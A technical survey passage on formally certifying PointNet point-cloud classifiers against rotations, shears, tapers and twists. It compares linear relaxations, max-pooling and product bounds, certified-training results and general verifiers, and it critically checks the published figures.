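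This enclosure is very loose. The two lines, 1 − θ − 2.47 and 1 − θ + 1.23, are 3.70 apart, but the point moves on a circle only 2.83 in diameter. The constant bounds −1 and 2 are closer together. The true remainder lies between −1.57 and 0. Part of the excess arises because a bracket of −2 would need a cosine of 1 and a sine of −1 at the same angle, which is impossible. The best possible lines are 1 − θ above and −0.637θ below, and their average distance is exactly 1. DeepG3D would approach these lines with enough samples.

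Now take the same point and ±1°, which is 0.01745 radians. The sine lies between −0.01745 and 0.01745 and the cosine between 0.99985 and 1, so the bracket lies in [−1.0175, −0.9824]. The factor θ² is at most 0.000305. The remainder therefore lies in [−0.000155, 0], and the x-coordinate satisfies

1 − θ − 0.000155 ≤ cos θ − sin θ ≤ 1 − θ.

The angle is 90 times smaller and the band is about 24,000 times narrower. The square of the angle accounts for a factor of 8,100. The remaining factor of about three comes from the bracket, which interval arithmetic bounds much more tightly over a short range. At small angles the width is almost exactly proportional to the square of the angle, so going from ±1° to ±2° multiplies it by 4.07.

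At ±1°, constant bounds are 0.035 apart, more than 200 times as wide as the Taylor3D band. The best possible pair of lines is 0.000152 apart on average, so Taylor3D is only about 2% looser. Over such a short range, the coordinate is almost a parabola, and the best linear bounds on a parabola are two parallel lines, the tangent at the midpoint and the line through the end points. Taylor3D always produces parallel lines, so its bounds are close to the best possible over 2° but much looser than the best over 180°.

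Splitting therefore works very well for rotation about one axis. Lorenz and colleagues cut a range of ±60° into 60 pieces of 2° each and use the tangent at the midpoint of each piece. Within a piece, the band for a point at distance r from the axis is at most about 0.00015·r wide. However, the verifier must analyze the network once for each piece, and with several parameters, the numbers of pieces for each parameter multiply.

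Later work has improved on DeepG's bounds for images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) extends the sampling, optimization and shifting steps to bounds made of several linear pieces, which can follow a curve more closely than one line. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which tightens the linear relaxation and the Lipschitz optimization and runs on graphics processors. These improvements probably help point clouds less when the parameter range is split into small pieces, since in the example a single pair of lines for ±1° is already within 0.00016 of the true position.

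### Shear, taper and twist

A shear adds θ1·z to x and θ2·z to y. These expressions are linear in the parameters, so their second derivatives and the remainder are zero. The upper and lower lines therefore coincide, and the enclosure is exact for any parameter range. If a shear certificate fails, the bounds on the moved points are not the cause.

For the taper in 3DCertify, the x-coordinate is x·(1 + θ2·z + θ1²·z/2), which is linear in θ2 and quadratic in θ1. The remainder is ½·x·z·(θ1 − t1)². For the point (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), it lies between 0 and 0.0015 when the range is ±0.1, and reaches 0.006 at ±0.2. The second derivative is constant, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the remainder. However, when the range is centred on zero, the slope with respect to θ1 is zero at the midpoint, so θ1 drops out of the linear bounds and only adds a separate margin to each coordinate. The bounds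 therefore no longer reflect that a single θ1 moves all the points together.

In a twist the angle is θ·z, so every derivative with respect to θ brings out another factor of z. The remainder for the x-coordinate is

R = −½·z²·(x cos(ξz) − y sin(ξz))·(θ − t)².

Points at height 0 have no remainder. Apart from slight changes in the bracket, a point at height 0.5 has a quarter of the remainder of a point at height 1 with the same x and y. For (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), interval arithmetic bounds R between −0.0024 and 0 for a twist of ±10°, and between −0.0097 and 0 for ±20°. The largest remainders in the unit sphere occur at a height of about ±0.82, because points nearer the top or bottom are closer to the axis.

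These formulas appear to contain two misprints in the appendix by Lorenz and colleagues. One slope in the twist formula has θ where the midpoint t belongs, and the derivative of the vertical rotation has z as its third entry instead of 0.

### Several transformations in a row

When an object turns and bends at the same time, enclosing the result of the first transformation and then enclosing the second transformation of that enclosure adds slack at each step. Balunović and colleagues tested this stepwise approach on images, using linear bounds for every addition and multiplication. For shifts of a quarter of a pixel, it certified 14% of images, compared with 90% for DeepG.

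3DCertify therefore treats the whole chain as one function. Let u = f(p, φ) be the point after the first transformation and h = g(u, θ) its position after the second. The chain rule gives the slope with respect to the first parameter as a sum over the three coordinates of u:

∂h/∂φ = Σₖ (∂g/∂uₖ)·(∂uₖ/∂φ).

Differentiating again gives

∂²h/∂φ² = Σₖ (∂g/∂uₖ)·(∂²uₖ/∂φ²) + Σₖ Σₘ (∂²g/∂uₖ∂uₘ)·(∂uₖ/∂φ)·(∂uₘ/∂φ).

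If f and g are twice continuously differentiable, every factor is continuous, so h is twice continuously differentiable. The Taylor formulas then apply to h and, by repeating the argument, to a chain of any length.

Combining transformations can introduce mixed second derivatives. For example, after a rotation by φ and then a simple taper with θ1 = 0 and θ2 = θ, the x-coordinate is h = u₁·(1 + θz), where u₁ and u₂ are the horizontal coordinates after the rotation. The second derivative is −u₁·(1 + θz) with respect to φ and zero with respect to θ. The mixed derivative is −u₂·z, a term that neither transformation has on its own. Two parameters give three different second derivatives. A twist, a taper and a rotation together have four parameters, two of them from the taper, which give ten different second derivatives.

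The mixed terms can make Taylor3D noticeably looser. A rotation by φ and a twist by θ about the same axis turn a point by φ + θz in total, so the remainder contains the factor (φ + θz)². Interval arithmetic evaluates its three terms φ², 2zφθ and z²θ² separately. For a point at height 0.5, a rotation of ±1° and a twist of ±20°, the true factor lies between 0 and 0.0369. Evaluating the terms separately gives −0.0061 to 0.0369, because it allows the middle term to be negative while the other two are zero. Without the rotation the range is 0 to 0.0305, so adding the ±1° rotation widens the interval by about 40%.

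### Certified ratios

Lorenz and colleagues tested both relaxations on their 64-point PointNet. They mark rotations with a degree sign but list the twist ranges as plain numbers, 10 and 20. These are almost certainly degrees, or more precisely degrees per unit of height. Chu and colleagues read them as degrees in their comparison, and 20 radians would turn the top of the object more than three full circles. The times in the table are for calculating the linear bounds only.

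| Transformation | Range (±) | Certified, Taylor3D | Certified, DeepG3D | Time, Taylor3D | Time, DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear | 0.02 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 0.07 ms | 230 ms |
| Shear | 0.03 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0.07 ms | 228 ms |
| Taper | 0.1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.46 ms | 232 ms |
| Taper | 0.2 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 0.47 ms | 232 ms |
| Twist | 10° | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0.70 ms | 209 ms |
| Twist | 20° | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0.64 ms | 211 ms |
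| Rotation about z, then twist | 1°, 10° | 57.6% | 60.9% | 3.04 ms | 580 ms |
| Rotation about z, then twist | 1°, 20° | 7.6% | 16.3% | 3.21 ms | 515 ms |
| Rotation about z, then taper | 1°, 0.1 | 69.6% | 68.5% | 4.64 ms | 531 ms |
| Rotation about z, then taper | 1°, 0.2 | 20.7% | 20.7% | 4.54 ms | 918 ms |
| Rotation about z, then taper, then twist | 1°, 0.1, 10° | 20.7% | 20.7% | 64.08 ms | 32,216 ms |
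| Rotation about z, then taper, then twist | 1°, 0.2, 20° | 5.4% | 5.4% | 65.04 ms | 65,447 ms |

These ranges are small, and the share of certified objects falls steeply as they grow. A shear of ±0.03 in both directions moves a point in the unit sphere by at most 0.042, yet 29.3% of objects have no certificate. Since the enclosure is exact for shear, these failures come from the network or from the analysis of its layers. A twist of ±10° can move a point about twice as far, up to 0.087, but more objects are provably robust to it. A plausible reason is that the network was trained with random rotations about the vertical axis, and a twist rotates each horizontal slice about that same axis.

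The ranges in this experiment were apparently not split, since rotations of ±1.5° about all three axes reach only 8.7%, compared with 58.7% for ±5° in the experiment with 2° pieces. If so, the low figures for taper and twist are partly due to the verifier having to handle wide ranges all at once. A ±20° twist has only one parameter, so ten pieces of 4° would cover it, and the certified ratio would very likely be higher than 23.9%.

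For each single transformation, the two relaxations certify the same share of objects. The gap is clearest for rotation followed by a ±20° twist, where DeepG3D certifies 16.3% and Taylor3D 7.6%. That is probably 15 objects against 7, since the percentages fit a total of 92 correctly classified objects. At ±10° the gap is three objects. The mixed term probably explains part of the gap at ±20°, since DeepG3D fits its lines to the combined function instead of adding up separate terms.

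Tighter lines don't always lead to more proofs. For rotation followed by a ±0.1 taper, Taylor3D certifies one more object than DeepG3D. DeepG3D minimizes the average distance between the line and each coordinate, but a proof has to show that the correct class scores higher than every other class at the network's output. A slightly looser line with a different slope can occasionally be better for showing this. A change in sampling or tolerance could also easily produce a difference of one object.

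### How much the faster method saves

Taylor3D is 300 to 500 times as fast as DeepG3D for taper and twist, and about 3,000 times as fast for shear. For two successive transformations, the speedup falls to between 110 and 200 times. It is about 1,000 times for the widest triple composition, where Taylor3D takes 65 milliseconds and DeepG3D takes 65 seconds. Doubling the taper and twist ranges of the triple composition left Taylor3D's time almost unchanged, because it evaluates the same formulas whatever the range. DeepG3D's time doubled, presumably because a wider range must be split more before the limit on the violation is tight enough.

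Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this speed would allow certificates in real time, but the linear bounds are only the first stage. In another experiment on 64-point clouds, their network analysis took 56 to 119 seconds on average, depending on a setting for the pooling layer. If the same analysis took about a minute here, Taylor3D would cut the total time for the widest triple composition roughly in half, but it would save only about a quarter of a second for a single transformation. Balunović and colleagues found a similar imbalance for large image networks, where the bounds took 25 seconds on average and the verifier took 528 seconds for one network and 1,652 for another. So even with a faster relaxation, the objection by Pérez and colleagues that 3DCertify requires too much computation to be practical still holds.

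The saving matters more for very large clouds, because DeepG3D repeats its search for every point. Lorenz and colleagues timed both relaxations on clouds as large as those from laser scanners on cars, running Taylor3D on one processor thread and DeepG3D on 16.

| Points | Rotation about z, Taylor3D | Rotation about z, DeepG3D | Twist, Taylor3D | Twist, DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.036 s | 393 s | 0.070 s | 366 s |
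| 200,000 | 0.070 s | 887 s | 0.169 s | 848 s |
| 300,000 | 0.104 s | 1,502 s | 0.266 s | 1,496 s |

With 300,000 points, DeepG3D takes 25 minutes for one parameter range, and splitting that range would multiply the time. Taylor3D takes about a tenth of a second for the rotation and a quarter of a second for the twist.

These runs produced bounds on the points but no certificates. The largest clouds for which Lorenz and colleagues report complete proofs have 2,048 points, and those proofs cover small independent shifts of each point. With 300,000 points, the same PointNet would have about 400 million ReLUs before its pooling layer, and the verifier would have to bound each one.

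## Carrying the bounds through the network: max pooling, T-Nets and training

3DCertify's second stage carries the linear bounds on the moved points through PointNet's layers to the class scores. Much of the precision lost in this stage is lost at the global max pooling layer. Lorenz and colleagues measured the average distance between DeepPoly's upper and lower bounds after every layer of PointNet and found that it began to grow sharply right after the pooling.

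### Why a maximum over many points loses precision

For one feature, let x₁ to x_N be its values at the N points of a cloud. The verifier has already bounded each xᵢ between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The pooling layer outputs y, the largest of the N values. DeepPoly's lower bound is y ≥ xⱼ, where xⱼ is the input with the highest lower limit. This always holds because y is at least as large as every input. An upper bound is harder to find because the point with the largest value may change with the angle. DeepPoly uses a constant, the highest of the upper limits.

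A constant bound does not vary with the inputs or the rotation angle. When the verifier works backwards from the gap between two class scores, it replaces every pooled feature that favours the rival class with that feature's upper bound. If that bound is a constant, the substitution stops there, and the verifier must allow for the feature reaching its maximum at the same angle where the other features reduce the gap most, even if no such angle exists. Constant bounds on the moved points cause the same problem one stage earlier.

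### 3DCertify's upper bound

3DCertify first checks whether one input to the max pooling always exceeds the others. For example, if x₁ lies in [−1, −0.1] and x₂ in [0, 1], then x₂ is always larger, so the output y is exactly x₂.

If x₁ lies in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1], either input can be the larger one. DeepPoly's bounds are then x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1. 3DCertify looks at the two cases separately: y = x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂, and y = x₂ where x₂ ≥ x₁. Each case is a flat-sided region in the space of (x₁, x₂, y). 3DCertify collects the corners of both regions and uses a standard algorithm, the double description method, to find the sides of the smallest convex shape around them. Two of those sides limit y from above:

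y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2·x₁ + x₂,

y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂.

DeepPoly can store only one upper function per neuron, so 3DCertify keeps the one with the smaller maximum. The first can reach 1.25 and the second only 1, so the final bounds are x₂ ≤ y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂. At x₂ = 0, the upper bound is now 0.25 instead of 1. The average gap between the bounds over the range of x₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

The double description method takes exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows, and PointNet's max pooling has one input per point for each feature. 3DCertify therefore divides the inputs into groups of up to about ten, bounds the maximum of each group, and then bounds the maximum of those maxima. A 64-point cloud in groups of eight needs eight group maxima and one final maximum for each feature, or 9,216 maxima for all 1,024 features.

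In theory, a single large group would give the tightest bound. Lorenz and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8 and 12 on 64-point clouds rotated by ±3° about the vertical, and all three sizes certified 93.5% of objects. The time per cloud rose from 56 to 76 to 119 seconds, and still larger groups would have taken more than three hours. They conclude that grouping does not limit the method. But DeepPoly's constant bound already certifies 91.3% of the same objects, a difference of only about two objects, so a loss of precision from grouping could easily go undetected in this test.

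### What happens as the cloud grows

Varying the number of points is a better test. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate PointNet for each cloud size and certified rotations of ±3° about the vertical axis without splitting the range of angles.

| Points | DeepPoly's constant bound | 3DCertify's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% |
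| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

The largest gain is 15.6 percentage points, or about 14 of 90 objects, for clouds of 256 points. An older linear bound for max pooling, from the image verifier CNN-Cert, certified at most 6.7% of objects at any cloud size.

At 1,024 points, the size that PointNet normally reads, 3DCertify proves only 37.1% of objects robust to a rotation of three degrees. Its best-known result, 95.7% of objects for ±60°, uses 64-point clouds and splits the rotation range into 2° pieces. Splitting would surely help larger clouds too, because smaller pieces narrow the range of every feature, so more of the maxima have one input that is certain to be the largest. But Lorenz and colleagues report no rotation results with splitting for classifiers of that size.

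For part segmentation, they report that 95.5% of the correctly labelled points provably keep their label for rotations of ±5°, using 1,024 points and 5° pieces. Segmentation probably suffers less from the pooling because the network also passes each point's own features directly to the later layers, and it pools only 128 features instead of 1,024. The measure is also more forgiving, because a few unprovable points barely change the share of certified points, whereas a classifier is certified for the whole object or not at all.

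### MaxLin: the same line from a formula

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced MaxLin, which needs neither the double description method nor the groups. Let a be the input with the highest upper limit, let l and u be its own limits, and let v be the second-highest upper limit among all the inputs. If l is at least v, then a always wins and y = a. Otherwise,

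y ≤ v + (u − v)/(u − l) · (a − l).

This line equals v at a = l and u at a = u. When another input is the largest, y is at most v, while the line is at least v. When a is the largest, y = a, and the line stays above a until they meet at u. In the earlier example, a is x₂, with l = 0, u = 1 and v = 0.25, and the formula gives 0.25 + 0.75·x₂, the same as 3DCertify's bound. For the lower bound, MaxLin picks the input with the highest midpoint instead of the highest lower limit.

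The slope of the line, (u − v)/(u − l), also helps explain why large clouds are difficult. In a cloud of a thousand points, many points have similar values for any given feature, so the two highest upper limits tend to be close. If v is 0.95 instead of 0.25, the bound becomes 0.95 + 0.05·a, which is hardly better than the constant 1.

No single linear bound calculated from the input ranges alone can improve on DeepPoly's constant, u, by more than (u − v)/2 on average. When a is at its highest and all the other inputs are at their lowest, the maximum is u. When a is at its lowest and all the others are at their highest, the maximum is at least v. The centre of the box of possible inputs is halfway between these two points, so any linear upper bound must be at least (u + v)/2 there. A linear function's average over a box equals its value at the centre, so the bound's average must also be at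 least (u + v)/2. In the two-input example, the largest possible average improvement is 0.375, and both of 3DCertify's candidate lines achieve it.

MaxLin improves on earlier methods by how it chooses among equally tight linear bounds. Earlier methods made the bound as tight as possible for the pooling layer alone. Xiao and colleagues measure tightness over the pooling layer and the preceding ReLU together, which suits PointNet, where a ReLU comes directly before the pooling.

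They tested this on PointNets with ordinary training, using the 3DCertify software. Their text mentions seven networks, but their table lists five. The certificates cover independent shifts of up to 0.005 in each coordinate of each point, but not rotations.

| Points | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | MaxLin | Time, 3DCertify | Time, MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 18 s | 11 s |
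| 32 | 54.9% | 58.5% | 64.6% | 35 s | 18 s |
| 64 | 32.6% | 40.7% | 47.7% | 96 s | 37 s |
| 128 | 4.5% | 11.4% | 14.8% | 207 s | 86 s |
| 256 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 495 s | 200 s |

Xiao and colleagues call these figures certified accuracy, but they fit totals of 77 to 89 objects, not 100, so they are almost certainly certified ratios. MaxLin is never worse than 3DCertify and takes about half the time. Its gain at 64 points, about six objects out of 86, casts some doubt on the finding that 3DCertify loses nothing by using groups, although MaxLin's different lower bound may account for part of the gain. Xiao and colleagues attribute the ties at 16 and 256 points to a shift too small to separate the methods. That may be true at 16 points, but at 256 the shift looks too large, since almost every proof fails.

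Independent shifts of the points are much harder to certify than rotations of a similar size. A 3° rotation can move a point on the unit sphere by 0.052, ten times the shift in this table, yet 3DCertify certifies 93.5% of 64-point clouds for that rotation and only 40.7% for the shift. The rotation has one parameter, while the shifts of 64 points have 192, three for each point.

### Training a network that is easier to certify

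The networks so far were trained in the ordinary way, without trying to make them provable. Lorenz and colleagues compared three ways of training PointNet, using independent shifts of up to 0.01 in each coordinate.

Natural training uses the clouds as they are. Adversarial training moves the points one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the shifted cloud. It uses a single step because stronger attacks with many steps would take too long. Interval-based training, or provable training, replaces each coordinate with its whole range and passes the ranges through every layer. It then trains on the worst outcome within the output ranges, with the correct class at its lowest score and every other class at its highest. The network therefore learns weights that keep the ranges narrow.

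They also replaced max pooling with average pooling, which takes the mean of each feature over the points. The mean is linear, so DeepPoly represents it exactly for a cloud of any size.

| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified ratio, 64 points | Certified ratio, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Natural | 85.7% | 86.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Max | Adversarial | 84.4% | 85.6% | 22.2% | 3.2% |
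| Max | Interval-based | 77.6% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| Average | Natural | 81.9% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% | 80.7% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Average | Interval-based | 72.7% | 72.6% | 85.3% | 76.7% |

With max pooling and 64 points, interval-based training lowers accuracy by 8.1 percentage points and raises the certified ratio from zero to 91.4%. Multiplying the accuracy by the certified ratio gives a certified accuracy of roughly 71%. That seems a good trade-off for most safety purposes, but it may not suit a system that also needs high accuracy on undisturbed objects.

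The adversarially trained networks show the effect of cloud size most clearly. Increasing the cloud from 64 to 256 points reduces the certified ratio from 22.2% to 3.2% with max pooling, but only from 47.7% to 43.7% with average pooling. Since DeepPoly handles the average exactly, this suggests that the falling ratios for rotation are due more to the verifier's loose bound on the maximum than to fragile networks.

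Max pooling is still the better choice overall. Average pooling lowers accuracy under all three kinds of training, and its certified ratio falls behind when training uses intervals. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to intervals being less precise for averages than for maxima. A max pooling network they trained with intervals on clouds of 2,048 points reached 77.4% accuracy and a certified ratio of 94.9%, so proofs are still possible on large clouds when the network is trained for them.

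The study rotates objects only during preprocessing, where each gets the usual random turn about the vertical, and its certificates are for independent shifts of the points. A certificate for shifts of 0.01 also covers rotations of up to about 0.57° about any axis, because these move no point of the unit sphere further than 0.01. The study leaves open whether interval-based training on the angle itself would make wide rotations provable at 1,024 points.

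### T-Nets: multiplying two uncertain quantities

The PointNet that 3DCertify verifies leaves out the T-Nets, which predict matrices that ideally turn the object into a standard pose. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) compared PointNets with the same number of layers and measured an accuracy of 81.3% with a T-Net and 74.1% without. The gap need not be that large, since the version that Lorenz and colleagues trained without T-Nets reaches 85.7% on 64 points.

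T-Nets are hard to verify because the network multiplies the points by a matrix that also depends on the point cloud. Unlike the fixed weights of an ordinary linear layer, the matrix entries change as the object turns, so each new coordinate is a sum of three products in which both factors are uncertain. DeepPoly's relaxations cover functions of one variable, such as the ReLU, and maxima, but not products of this kind. The T-Net also contains its own max pooling layer, which loosens the bounds on the matrix before the multiplication.

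Mu and colleagues built 3DVerifier to bound the products of coordinates and matrix entries that arise in T-Nets. Suppose a coordinate x lies between l and u, and a matrix entry m lies between p and q. Both x − l and m − p are at least zero, so their product is too, and expanding it gives the lower bound xm ≥ px + lm − lp. Expanding (x − l)(q − m) ≥ 0 gives the upper bound xm ≤ qx + lm − lq.

x·m ≥ p·x + l·m − l·p

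x·m ≤ q·x + l·m − l·q

For x in [0.4, 0.6] and m in [0.9, 1.1], the lower and upper bounds on xm are 0.9x + 0.4m − 0.36 and 1.1x + 0.4m − 0.44. At x = 0.5 and m = 1 they are 0.49 and 0.51, and the true product is 0.5. The gap between the bounds is (q − p)·(x − l). Its average is half the product of the widths of the two ranges, here 0.02, so halving both ranges cuts the average gap to a quarter.

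Working backwards through a multiplication takes a lot of computation, because the substitution has to follow both factors through their own layers. 3DVerifier instead calculates linear bounds on both factors in terms of the input points once, going forwards, and combines them into bounds on the product. For later layers, the backward substitution stops at the multiplication and uses these bounds, which are already in terms of the input points. Mu and colleagues took this idea from a verifier for Transformers, the networks behind language models, because Transformers also multiply uncertain quantities.

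### What 3DVerifier certified

3DVerifier certifies classifiers against independent shifts of the points, not against rotation, shearing, tapering or twisting. For each of 100 ModelNet40 objects, Mu and colleagues used a binary search to look for the largest shift that the verifier can prove does not change the classification, and they report the average. They first compared 3DVerifier with 3DCertify on networks with max pooling and no T-Net. In this comparison, the limit on the shift applies to each coordinate separately, and the times are for one step of the search.

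| Points | Layers | Certified shift, 3DVerifier | Certified shift, 3DCertify | Time, 3DVerifier | Time, 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 0.0137 | 0.0079 | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 64 | 9 | 0.0051 | 0.0036 | 8.3 s | 51.4 s |
| 512 | 5 | 0.0108 | 0.0070 | 7.7 s | 18.5 s |
| 1,024 | 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0085 | 14.4 s | 21.0 s |

For the nine-layer network on 512 points, 3DCertify stopped after a few objects, and on ten objects it took 487 seconds per step, against 58 for 3DVerifier. The speed advantage looks real. The larger certified shifts need more caution, because 3DVerifier's upper bound for max pooling is wrong as Mu and colleagues print it. Under this bound, the maximum never exceeds the input with the highest upper limit. In the two-input example this would mean y ≤ x₂, which fails at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, where y is 0.25. If the software uses this bound, its certificates for max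 pooling networks are not proofs. If the printed bound is a misprint for DeepPoly's constant, the max pooling bound is looser than 3DCertify's and cannot explain the larger shifts. 3DVerifier also certifies larger shifts with average pooling, 0.0122 against 0.0080, although both tools should then treat every layer the same way.

With a T-Net, the nine-layer network on 64 points has an average certified shift of 0.541, about a hundred times the 0.0051 without one. This is hard to believe for clouds scaled to the unit sphere. Suppose two objects with different labels are each certified for shifts of 0.541. If their points can be paired so that no pair differs by more than 1.08 in any coordinate, the cloud halfway between the two objects lies inside both certified regions and would have to have both labels. Coordinates in the unit sphere run only from −1 to 1, so such a pairing should exist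 for most pairs of objects. The clouds in this experiment may be on a different scale, but Mu and colleagues do not mention one.

Another entry has a similar problem. For the five-layer network with average pooling, the smallest certified shift over all objects is 0.021, but the smallest successful attack is about 0.01. If both figures cover the same objects, at least one object is certified for a shift larger than one that fools the network.

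The formulas for the product are correct whatever the status of these numbers, and in principle they could be combined with 3DCertify's bounds on rotated points. Over a 2° piece, a coordinate varies by up to 0.035. The matrix entries of a T-Net that perfectly undid the rotation would vary by about as much, so the slack in each product would average around 0.0006. That is small, but the T-Net's own pooling layer would widen the range of the entries, possibly by a lot. I found no published proof for a PointNet with T-Nets under rotation.

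### General verifiers that handle sines and products

Recent general-purpose verifiers handle sines and products directly, which could make a specialised tool like 3DCertify less necessary. A rotated coordinate x·cos θ − y·sin θ is a fixed linear combination of a sine and a cosine, so a verifier that can bound both functions could treat the angle as the network's only input and the rotation as its first layer. Products of uncertain quantities appear in rotations about several axes and in T-Nets.

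Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe GenBaB, the best-developed tool of this kind, in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It starts with ordinary linear bounds. If the proof fails, it chooses one neuron, splits its range in two, and calculates new bounds for each half. It discards the halves it can prove safe and keeps splitting the others until none remain or time runs out. The natural place to split a ReLU is at zero, where it bends, but a sine has no such point. GenBaB therefore calculates in advance the splits that leave the least space between the upper and lower lines, and looks them up during the proof.

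On small image classifiers with sine activations, GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100 difficult cases. On two image Transformers, which contain both ReLUs and products, it raised the number from 1 to 49 and from 3 to 72. Cutting only the ReLUs gave 47 and 70, so also cutting products added just two proofs for each Transformer. The same might hold for a PointNet with T-Nets, where the ReLUs far outnumber the products. Size is another obstacle. A PointNet on 64 points has more than 86,000 ReLUs, while the largest feed-forward networks in these tests have 2,000 neurons, and GenBaB verified only 22 of 100 cases on the sine version of those.

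GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international competition for such tools in 2023 and 2024. It may not solve the pooling problem, however. On an image network with max pooling, Xiao and colleagues certified up to 9.1 percentage points more with MaxLin than with the version of α,β-CROWN available at the time, and up to 96 times faster.

Methods that bound one neuron at a time lose precision even for simple ReLUs. Bounds that involve several neurons at once are tighter but take much longer to calculate, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calculates them for only some of the neurons. For shifts with a limit on their total length, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that its bounds can be tighter than standard ones by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs, which is almost 14 for 64 points with three coordinates each.

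A verification method for control systems may be the closest in structure to certifying a classifier on rotated point clouds. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies systems that are steered by a neural network and move according to nonlinear equations. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses the equations of motion between linear functions, places them in the same graph as the network, and decides at each step whether to refine an enclosure or split a neuron. Replacing the equations of motion with a rotation would give much the same problem that 3DCertify solves in two separate stages. A joint method could split the range of angles where that helps most, instead of into equal pieces.

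*Abstract Rendering* (2025) is the closest related work for three-dimensional scenes. It computes upper and lower bounds on every pixel of an image as the camera moves within a stated range, for scenes made of many small translucent blobs. The difficulty is similar to that of max pooling. A pixel's colour depends on which blobs lie in front, their order can change as the camera moves, and merging all the possible orders makes the bounds too loose.

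We found no published run of any of these verifiers on PointNet under rotation. Shi and colleagues mainly tested feed-forward networks, recurrent networks, Transformers and a power-grid model, and CLIPPER is aimed at control. The only general verifier with a reported rotation result on PointNet is still Xu and colleagues' 2020 software, which Lorenz and colleagues ran on their own bounds for ±1°.

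## Why rotations about several axes are harder to certify

The widest rotation ranges proved so far, up to ±60°, are for turns about the vertical axis, which take one angle to describe. A scanner can also pitch forwards or roll sideways, and a general rotation takes three angles to describe. When all three vary, 3DCertify can prove ranges of only a few degrees.

### Images have one angle but need interpolation

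Rotating a photograph in its own plane involves a single angle but requires interpolation. Balunović and colleagues give an example in which neighbouring pixels are two units apart. After a rotation of −45°, the pixel at (5, 1) traces back to (2.83, 4.24) in the original image, which lies between four pixels. Its new brightness is a weighted average of theirs, with weights of about 3%, 35%, 5% and 57%, and comes to roughly 0.30. The weights change with the angle, and a verifier has to bound the result for every pixel. Rotating a point in a point cloud needs no interpolation, only expressions such as x·cos θ − y·sin θ.

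Points should therefore be easier to certify than images when there is one angle. The published percentages are higher for points, but much of the gap comes from the width of the pieces. Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of correctly classified handwritten digits for ±30°, while 3DCertify certified 95.7% of objects for ±60°. Cohen and colleagues ran the same digit network with 6° pieces and certified 86 of the 98 digits it classified correctly, which is again 87.8%. With 1° pieces they certified all 98. 3DCertify used 2° pieces, and its network is roughly nine times as large as the digit network.

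Photographs are harder to certify than digits. Cohen and colleagues certified 65 of 74 correctly classified images for ±10° on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, they certified 18 of 59 for ±5°, even when they split the range of angles into pieces only 0.02° wide.

Images have no counterpart to a three-axis rotation. Turning a photographed chair about its vertical axis would reveal a side that isn't in the photo, so image verifiers handle only rotations in the plane of the picture. They also struggle with several parameters, which arise when a rotation is combined with other changes. Balunović and colleagues certified only 34.0% of digits for a combination of scaling by ±5%, rotation by ±5° and slight changes in contrast and brightness. An attack that tried 100 random combinations per digit never fooled the network, so many of the proofs probably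 failed because the method is loose.

Separately moving objects also add parameters. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) bounds the image of a robot arm with two links. The first link's position depends only on its own angle θ1. The second link turns by θ2 and also shifts with the end of the first link, to (r·cos θ1, r·sin θ1), where r is the first link's length. Its position in the image therefore depends on both angles, much as a point's position does after turns about two axes.

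### Three angles in one formula

The result of rotating an object about several axes depends on the order of the rotations. A 90° rotation about the x-axis moves a point at the top of an object from (0, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 0), and a 90° rotation about the z-axis then moves it to (1, 0, 0). In the opposite order, the rotation about z leaves the point in place and the rotation about x moves it to (0, −1, 0). For 5° rotations, the two results differ by a rotation of only about 0.4°, but a proof that assumes one order strictly covers only that order.

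Chu and colleagues write the combined rotation as R = Rz(γ)·Ry(β)·Rx(α), which turns the object by α about x, then by β about y, then by γ about z. Multiplying out the matrices gives the new first coordinate of a point (x, y, z):

X = x·cos β·cos γ + y·(sin α·sin β·cos γ − cos α·sin γ) + z·(cos α·sin β·cos γ + sin α·sin γ).

The rotated x-coordinate reduces to x·cos γ − y·sin γ when α = β = 0. With three angles, it depends on all three of the point's coordinates, and its terms contain products of up to three sines and cosines.

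Taylor3D bounds the remainder after the tangent with second derivatives. One angle has one second derivative, whereas three angles have six for each coordinate. Three of them are mixed:

∂²X/∂α∂β = (y·cos α − z·sin α)·cos β·cos γ

∂²X/∂α∂γ = y·(sin α·cos γ − cos α·sin β·sin γ) + z·(cos α·cos γ + sin α·sin β·sin γ)

∂²X/∂β∂γ = (x·sin β − y·sin α·cos β − z·cos α·cos β)·sin γ

Close to zero these are approximately y, z and 0, and the remainder is approximately

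−x·(β² + γ²)/2 + y·α·β + z·α·γ.

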